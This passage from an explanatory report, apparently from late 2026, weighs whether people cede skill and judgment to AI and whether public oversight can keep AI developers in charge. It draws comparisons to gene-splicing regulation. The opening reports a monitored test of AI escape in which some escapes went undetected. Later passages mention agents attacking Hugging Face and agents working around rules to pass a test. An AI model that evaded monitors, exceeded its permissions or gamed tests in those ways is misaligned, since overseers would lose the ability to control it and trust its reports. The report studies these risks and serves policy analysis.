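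These percentages leave out the runs in which a model refused to try. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in at most about 16% of all its runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards turned off. The researchers had told it to escape, so the test measured its ability and some willingness to obey, and does not show that it wanted to escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but saw no sign that the decline would reverse on its own.

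AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes oversight as a way to track agents while they work and to understand incidents afterwards. Wijk and colleagues could investigate the motives behind the Hugging Face attack because the agents had written so much down. If future agents write out less of their reasoning, investigators may have only the actions as evidence, and an over-persistent agent can take the same actions as one with a hidden goal.

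## Do people give up skill and judgment to AI?

If people are losing mastery by depending on AI, it should show in what they can still do without it and in how readily they let it decide for them. For example, a doctor might examine the bowel with a camera while an AI program marks suspicious growths on the screen. If she finds fewer growths with the program off than she did before she started using it, she has lost skill. If she notices something odd but moves on because the program has not marked it, she has deferred to it in that one decision. In either case, she might still be able to go back to working without it. Her hospital loses the practical option of going back only when it can no longer find or train enough doctors to work unaided, or could do so only at a ruinous cost.

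### Looking for polyps with the program off

Doctors use colonoscopy to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres began using an AI program for this in late 2021 as part of a trial. The program switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the doctors' unassisted examinations in the three months before the program arrived with those in the three months after.

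The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Before the program was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the decline runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

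Such experienced doctors probably did not forget in three months how to spot an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the program become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, they have lost a habit of attention, which they could probably recover faster than a forgotten skill.

The AI program may not have caused the fall in detection rates. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), thought this extra work might explain the fall. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which is to be expected if those rates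 had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous adenomas.

A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill in only this one study. In a later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested for lost skill in a different way, following 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates in the two countries are not directly comparable.

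| Share of examinations with a finding | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI. Their later rate without AI was also higher than before they used it, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors did the examinations. The experienced doctors' rates did not change significantly at any stage.

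Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's researchers, think the Polish decline may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. This is plausible, but the trial cannot rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial would also have missed any decline in finding polyps smaller than 5 millimetres.

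There is little evidence so far on whether doctors who learn with AI from the start do worse without it, but what exists suggests they do not. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors.

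### Asking Claude what to do

Deference is harder to study than polyp detection, because following good advice is often sensible. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025 for cases where deference might go wrong. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

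Some researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In the researchers' example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might persuade this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs above wildlife, or draft a public comment for them that does not express what they think.

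The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for these harms. Claude models sorted the conversations and rated each from "none" to "severe". A severe rating for value judgments, for example, meant that the user systematically handed moral questions to the AI. When people checked a sample, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of their own.

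Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The most common was severe potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076%, which would be about 76,000 conversations a day for a service that handles 100 million a day. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software.

The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In about 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had taken actions that did not fit their values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

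A small number of users addressed Claude as "Master" and called themselves its servants, though some of this was role-play. Others made Claude call them "Master". The software was meant to find people who submitted to the AI, but it flagged these conversations too.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs. This makes sense, because someone who believes a falsehood does not know that anything has gone wrong. Training AI to please users could therefore make the problem worse. In a test, a model that Anthropic had trained to predict people's preferences did not make the problem worse, but it did not reliably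 discourage potentially harmful answers either.

The share of rated conversations with potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, users had come to trust it more, or different people were leaving ratings.

The study has no comparison group. A friend might also have told someone to leave a partner, and a person with nobody to ask might have sent a worse message. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they could not follow anyone's judgment over time. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors.

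The study also provides little evidence about people who supervise AI agents, because it examined a chat assistant and screened out purely technical work. Researchers could measure how often people approve an agent's actions without checking them by inserting a few harmful actions into a long series of requests and counting how many people approve those. A high approval rate for ordinary requests would be weak evidence that people aren't checking, because most of those requests deserve approval.

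### Whether students learn less

Students can become dependent on AI by never learning a skill in the first place. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) discusses a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large US public university. Access to an AI tutor built into a course lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course, enough to take an average student to about the 36th percentile. Participation in the course's online system fell by 0.90 standard deviations, which suggests that the tutor displaced other ways of learning.

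This is a large effect in a real university, but grades can include homework and are an imperfect measure of what students can do alone. The trial involved only 30 instructors, so a few unusual classes could have influenced the result. It also tested the effect of offering a tutor, and that effect may depend on how students use the tutor.

A Stanford review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (AI Hub for Education, 2026), suggests that people do give up skill and judgment to AI. It draws on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI and schooling, only 52 of which met its standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. In the review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues concluded that students were more likely to learn when AI helped them understand new material than when it produced work for them, though neither use helped consistently. Schwartz (2026) reported on the review for Education Week in *Is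 AI Good or Bad for Learning?*

In one study, Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. Another study examined an online mathematics platform. After ChatGPT came out, students began to spend less time on practice problems written in words, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests, they also did worse on the problems written in words than on those with graphs. A general decline in students' effort would not easily explain this difference, because the comparison covers the same platform over the same period.

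By contrast, US college students who used ordinary chatbots to study unfamiliar material did better on later tests without AI. The difference between the two uses is still uncertain, because students who let AI write their essays may differ in other ways from those who ask it for explanations. The follow-up tests that found lasting gains came only three days to a week later, so they didn't measure the effects of years of use.

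The economist David Deming is more optimistic. Of 75 studies, Deming (2026) counts 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative in *The education of an AI skeptic*, but he agrees that letting AI think and write for students is harmful. Counts of positive results in this field need some caution, because Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit that found serious flaws in studies that pool earlier research on AI in education. The audit does not refute Deming's count, since he read individual studies, mostly randomised trials.

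### Skills people can afford to lose

People have given up many skills without losing power over their lives. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They think losing a skill disempowers someone only if that person needs the skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values, or act on those values.

This test is reasonable for one person in ordinary times, but it doesn't cover what happens if the technology fails. Giving up a skill is much safer when a society keeps the means to relearn it. In 2015, partly because of worries about attacks on GPS, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation, which it had dropped in the late 1990s. It could do this because the books and instruments still existed and some people still knew how to use them.

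It also matters whether people can notice the technology's mistakes. A driver who cannot read a map can still see that the road ends in a lake. But a doctor who has stopped looking carefully may not notice that the program has missed an adenoma, and the patient may find out only years later. To check the program, she needs the same skill she would be giving up. Students have a similar problem. In one study in the Stanford review, those who were better at filtering and checking AI's output learned the most from it.

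One side of the argument about colonoscopy is that losing the skill doesn't matter if AI helps find more cancer, or as an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre put it, "who cares if more cancer is identified". The other side is that a biased program could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. The argument for giving up the skill also depends on doctors doing better with AI than they used to do alone. In Poland, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, no better than the 28.4% they had managed before it was introduced. Randomised trials had found a gain of about eight percentage points from AI, but Budzyń and colleagues suspect that part of that gain came from doctors doing worse on the days without it.

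The comparison with GPS is weakest for personal decisions. A navigator can check a position against a landmark, but someone deciding whether to leave a partner has no outside measure of whether that fits their own values. People have always asked parents, priests and friends about such decisions. Asking an AI need not be worse, but a person who stops forming their own view has nothing to compare the answer with.

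The Norwegian trial comes closest to testing whether people can go back to working without AI, and its results are fairly reassuring about individual doctors who had already learned to do so. It could not show what would happen at a hospital that had stopped training people to work unaided, which would be in the same position as the two insurance firms whose reviewers had retired. The conversations with Claude and the studies of students do not test for this kind of loss either. Hospitals could at least check whether their doctors' unaided performance was declining by switching the program off on some days, as the Polish centres did.

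## Can public oversight keep makers in charge?

The President's Commission relied on public oversight to keep gene splicing under control. By 1982 scientists and federal officials had been supervising the laboratory work for several years. Their experience and the later history of biotechnology provide the best available test of whether oversight can keep a technology from becoming its makers' master. In 2026 AI companies and the US government began trying the same approach in a hurry.

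### From a pause to federal rules

The scientists doing gene splicing were the first to worry about it publicly. In 1973 a letter in the journal *Science* asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on the risks. In July 1974 Paul Berg called for a pause. Nobody could enforce it, but as far as anyone knows, scientists kept to it.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with four American lawyers and a large group of journalists. The scientists proposed lifting the pause for most experiments and matching the precautions to the risk. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and others were biological, which meant splicing genes only into organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

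The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned the proposals into guidelines, which its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) issued in June 1976, 23 months after Berg's appeal. Anyone who received federal money had to follow them, and the President's Commission heard that private companies did so voluntarily. Members of the next Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject and passed none. Cambridge, where Mayor Vellucci had held his hearings, wrote the guidelines into local law and applied them to industry too. Two states and several towns passed similar laws.

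RAC gradually relaxed the rules as scientists gained experience. At first, researchers had to show that an experiment was safe, but by 1982 the burden of proof for most experiments had shifted to objectors, who had to show that the experiment was dangerous. The commissioners noticed that this shift mattered, because when nobody can prove danger or safety, the side with the burden of proof loses. Still, early in 1982 RAC decided against turning its rules into a voluntary code, partly because some members feared that states and towns would respond with stricter rules of their own.

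The absence of known injuries by then does not prove that the rules worked, because the organisms may never have been very dangerous. The episode does show that researchers can stop before an accident and that regulators can start with strict rules and loosen them later. That is the right order for something that copies itself, because a regulator who starts with loose rules may find it too late to tighten them.

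NIH could also enforce its rules unusually well, because many of the people who wanted to splice genes needed its grants. It could punish them by withdrawing money, as it did with Martin Cline.

### What became of the Commission's oversight body

The commissioners thought RAC's task was too narrow because it covered laboratory accidents but not the intended uses of the technique. They wanted its successor to be independent of NIH, since an agency that pays for research has a reason to approve it. They cited the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, as an example to avoid.

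The commissioners suggested several designs for a new oversight body. One was a Genetic Engineering Commission of 11 to 15 people from outside government, most of whom could be non-scientists. They wanted the new body to have at least what they called "action-forcing power", meaning that federal agencies would have to publish its recommendations on regulation and then adopt them or explain why not. This was a clever compromise, because officials would find it awkward to ignore the body's advice even if it could not ban anything.

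Nobody created such a body. The President's Commission closed in 1983. RAC formed a group on human gene therapy, which published a list of questions for researchers in 1985, and RAC later discussed proposed trials in public. Congress set up its own Biomedical Ethics Board in 1985, but the board's advisory committee, which Capron chaired, collapsed around the end of the decade amid disputes over abortion. In 1986 the White House divided the regulation of biotechnology among existing agencies according to the product. The Commission therefore got public review of gene therapy, but inside the agency from which it had wanted to separate that review, and no one reviewed the whole field.

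Even RAC's role in overseeing trials shrank. NIH removed its power to approve gene therapy trials in 1997, and in 2019 ended its reviews of individual trials, renamed it and gave it a broader advisory role. These changes were defensible, since the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was already reviewing the trials. But the FDA judges whether treatments are safe and effective, and was not set up to decide what purposes genetic engineering should serve, the question the Commission had postponed.

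Courts supplied some of the missing oversight. In 1983 RAC approved the first outdoor test of an engineered bacterium, meant to protect crops from frost. Jeremy Rifkin and others sued, and in 1984 a federal judge blocked the test because NIH had not properly assessed its effects on the environment. Researchers carried it out in 1987 and found no harm. The bacterium was probably safe, but the test was the kind of release Chargaff had feared, and an expert committee had approved it without the assessment the law required.

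### A death, edited babies and mirror life

Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, had an inherited liver disorder that he controlled with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999 he took part in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where doctors infused him with a virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. He died four days later. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) had discussed the trial in public beforehand, but federal investigators found that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier patients, and that the consent form did not mention the deaths of monkeys in related experiments. The head of the institute running the trial had founded a company with a stake in the work.

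NIH then asked about similar trials and learned of 691 serious adverse events. Researchers had reported only 39 of them to NIH as the rules required. The overseers failed because they relied on the researchers for all their information, not because anything had escaped from anyone's control.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child followed. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit had called any such attempt irresponsible until it was safe and had broad public support. The Chinese court that sentenced him to three years in prison found that he had used forged ethics documents. The President's Commission had wanted especially close scrutiny of this sort of heritable change. Near-unanimous disapproval from other scientists did not prevent it and, as in Cline's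 case, the penalty came afterwards. That penalty may have deterred others, since nobody announced another such birth in the next few years.

Oversight bodies have also had trouble anticipating developments. In 2010 Craig Venter's team built a copy of a bacterium's whole genome from chemicals and used it to take over a cell of a related species. President Obama promptly asked his bioethics commission to study the implications. By December it had recommended "prudent vigilance", meaning that existing agencies should keep reassessing the risks as the field developed, rather than a moratorium or a new agency. Kurtoğlu, Yıldız and Arda (2024), in *The view of synthetic biology in the field of ethics*, found that publications on the ethics of synthetic biology became more common especially from 2011, after Venter's success. The commissioners of 1982 had hoped that ethical discussion would come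 first, because they thought such issues "better addressed in anticipation".

The warning about mirror life came much earlier in a technology's development. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Venter, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that kill ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it. It could therefore escape some of the checks that usually make a spliced bacterium die out. The scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells themselves, thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and urged that nobody build one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

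Nobody has shown that a gene-spliced organism caused an epidemic, although people still dispute whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident. On the whole, oversight of biotechnology has worked better when researchers acted before they had much to lose than when someone had a trial to finish or wanted to be first.

### The White House and the AI companies in 2026

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wanted the order to require tests for risks such as loss of control. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced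 models, which returned on 1 July. A Lawfare analysis of October 2026, *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

The withdrawal shows that a government can recall an AI model quickly if its developer still holds the only copies. That is mildly reassuring about escape, but less so about the concentration of power. RAC published its guidelines, so anyone could argue with them, but according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), officials would not disclose how the new arrangement worked. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the government blocked a model because it is dangerous or because officials dislike the company.

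Companies have also restrained themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This is better evidence of restraint than a promise, because OpenAI gave up a planned release. But OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and could have decided otherwise. The decision also didn't slow its competitors, whereas the pause of 1974 covered a whole field.

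Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, also from September, comes close to making the servant's role a written rule. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, in THE Journal, reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. That last requirement addresses what OpenAI's agents did when they could not pass their test honestly. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Only tests can show whether a model trained on the code would obey it.

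Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were in no rush to act. At the end of the month the White House produced a voluntary accord. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists independent audits and protections against unintended access to computer systems among its terms. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

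The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, now oversees the accord. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force is right to ask for these reports, given how little NIH had heard about gene therapy before Gelsinger died. But NIH also had a reporting rule, and researchers had mostly ignored it.

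The accord set no dates until 3 December, when six companies agreed to some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will each do the following:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

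The companies must hire their auditors by a certain date, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The pledges are also voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". The early gene-splicing rules were only partly binding too, but the agency behind them could cut off a scientist's funding.

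Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Representative George Brown made a similar suggestion in 1981, when he urged genetic engineering companies to form an open industrial council with the power to censure members and approve laboratories. But he thought a broader council that included lay people, lawyers and clergy should come first. He warned that an industry that shut itself off would "pay a penalty years hence" if some event forced a public inquiry. Similarly, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, thinks self-regulation can work, but only if government and others take part (*Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026).

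### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked for much more than the accord. He wants a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. It would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

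*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits at the same time, and that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Dario Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to restrain. *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (Political Wire, 2026) suggests that the companies may want rules that "block new competitors". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

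The charge is plausible because safety rules can cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. Suppose that complying costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but half for one that takes in $40 million. Exempting smaller developers would help, though the rules would still apply to any that grew into a serious rival.

The charge doesn't fit every part of the plan equally well. A compulsory wait would hurt the leading companies most, because they gain most from using AI to build AI. A government with the power to block training could use it against Anthropic, which had already lost two models for more than two weeks. A company that only wanted to keep out competitors would probably have omitted these parts. Whatever Amodei's motives, legislators can judge the rules by who would pay for them, who would appoint the regulators and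 whether a newcomer could comply.

Evans accused the geneticists of proposing advisory bodies too weak to regulate them. The September accord is more open to that criticism than Amodei's bill.

By early December Congress had three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system and give the government power to block dangerous models.

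| Bill | Who would test the models | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The regulator could limit how fast models' capabilities grow and require human oversight |

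Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with AI that helps build better AI, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. Its greatest weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

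A regulator needs both legal authority and the capacity to use it in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an earlier proposal that would require a federal centre to evaluate each model before release but give it no power to block one. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed centre would provide almost no oversight.

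None of the three bills is law, and any that passes may be vetoed. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the Trump administration prefers light regulation. Londono welcomes this as a chance to address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

### Whether the public can rely on AI developers

All of these arrangements rely on experts, and most of the experts on the newest models work for the companies that build them. The President's Commission thought the public can reasonably rely on experts to the extent that three conditions hold:

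1. The experts strongly agree.
2. Politics and other things unrelated to their competence do not unduly influence who counts as an expert.
3. The experts have no serious conflicts of interest.

The commissioners offered these as rules of thumb for judging experts repeatedly, because a field that meets them one year may not the next.

AI developers only partly meet the condition of agreement. Their leaders agree that an unregulated race is dangerous, but not on how to tell whether a particular model is safe, which is the judgement the public most needs to rely on. For instance, METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models was low in July 2026, but they were less confident in the evidence. The molecular biologists of 1982 were closer to agreement and had years of laboratory work to draw on.

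The selection of experts is a problem because only a developer's staff and the people it invites can study an unreleased model. Even a brilliant critic without access knows less about it than an average employee. The companies that signed the accord will also choose their own auditors. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but the law sets accounting standards and investors can sue an auditor who ignores them. AI auditors have no comparable rules to apply.

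Developers fail the condition about conflicts of interest, because they profit from releasing the models they assess. The public still has more reason to believe their warnings than their reassurances, because calling a product safe helps to sell it, which a warning usually doesn't. But a warning can also be self-serving, since investors can take it as a sign that the product is powerful, and it may help to bring in rules that suit the company.

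Government experts can also have conflicts of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the task force's purpose as securing US leadership in the AI race and protecting the American people's interests. The White House also announced the safety accord alongside support for building more data centres. The Atomic Energy Commission had combined promoting and policing in this way, and the Commission wanted to avoid repeating that. Putting government evaluators inside companies, as the SAFE AI Act would, deals with the developers' conflict of interest but not the government's.

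### How AI differs from gene splicing

| | Gene splicing, 1974–1982 | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Federal guidelines took 23 months, and scientists paused some experiments meanwhile | Development continues while Congress considers the rules |
| Number of actors | Many university laboratories and about 200 new companies | About five developers at the frontier |
| Copying | A living organism can copy itself if it finds a niche | Anyone can copy published weights, but running them takes computers |
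| Commercial pressure | Industry paid for a small but growing share of university research | Private companies pay for and own the leading models |
| Government's main lever | Research grants | Export controls and voluntary agreements |

People in 1982 also thought their technology was moving too fast. The commissioners wrote that "new" in molecular biology often meant the past few months, and that forecasts had frequently underestimated the pace of progress. But RAC could write its rules while the most worrying experiments were on hold. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He observes that within four years AI went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay is more than a third as long.

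The small number of developers makes oversight of AI easier. A government could put a team of inspectors in each of five companies, though it could never have put an inspector in every laboratory that spliced genes. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that, with so few developers, government assessments might be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

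This advantage lasts only while the developers keep their models private, since no inspector could visit everyone who runs a published model. An agreement among six American companies also does not bind foreign developers. Daws lists the security of open-weight models and talks with China among Nguyen's priorities for the task force. The Commission's argument that a ban would drive research abroad is weaker against inspections, because a company may tolerate them to stay near its staff and customers.

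The timing of checks also matters. Regulators traditionally inspect a product before it goes on sale, and the June order follows that approach. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a check 30 days before release would have come too late. The SAFE AI Act would cover this case because it requires tests before a company uses a model internally. RAC also regulated experiments, not just finished products.

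Commercial pressure is the difference that should most worry supporters of voluntary oversight. The 1974 pause delayed biologists' work and perhaps deprived them of some recognition, but few had investors waiting. There is also no market for mirror bacteria. A voluntary pause is much harder to maintain when several companies expect enormous profits and each fears the others. This is presumably why the companies' leaders are asking for laws after years of making promises, and why the accord, which has no penalties, is unlikely to hold if one signatory sees a large advantage in breaking it.

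### What surveys can and cannot show

The President's Commission cited a National Science Foundation survey in which Americans generally opposed restrictions on research, but almost two thirds thought that scientists should not pursue studies aimed at creating new life forms. The commissioners took this seriously but asked what people had meant by the term. A bacterium with a human insulin gene might count as a new life form, and so might a new variety of corn, but people may have been thinking of creatures that were partly human. In October 1982, a month before the report came out, the FDA approved insulin made by such bacteria. It became an ordinary medicine, so people may well object to the idea of creating new life forms and still accept the products.

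Americans are now at least as uneasy about AI:

- 64% said it is developing too fast and 8% too slowly (AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026).
- 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, in a September poll by Quinnipiac University that Our World in Data reported in November.
- 91% wanted the United States to set safety guardrails and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, in Quinnipiac polling reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

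Comparing these figures with the earlier one can't show whether AI frightens people more than gene splicing did, because the survey questions differed, and opposing a line of research is different from wanting it to go more slowly.

A poll also can't show how likely AI is to escape control, because most respondents have no expertise on that question and the experts disagree. Polls are more useful for deciding how much risk to accept, because they show whether the people who would bear the risk are willing to. The commissioners wanted society to be able to give something like the "informed consent" that a patient gives before treatment. A large majority against the present pace is a good reason to doubt that the public has given such consent, even though a quick answer to a pollster is not itself informed consent.

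Polls are less helpful in choosing a policy. Someone who wants to ban superintelligence and someone who only wants outside testing could both say yes to guardrails, so the new Congress cannot use the 91% figure to decide which bill to pass.
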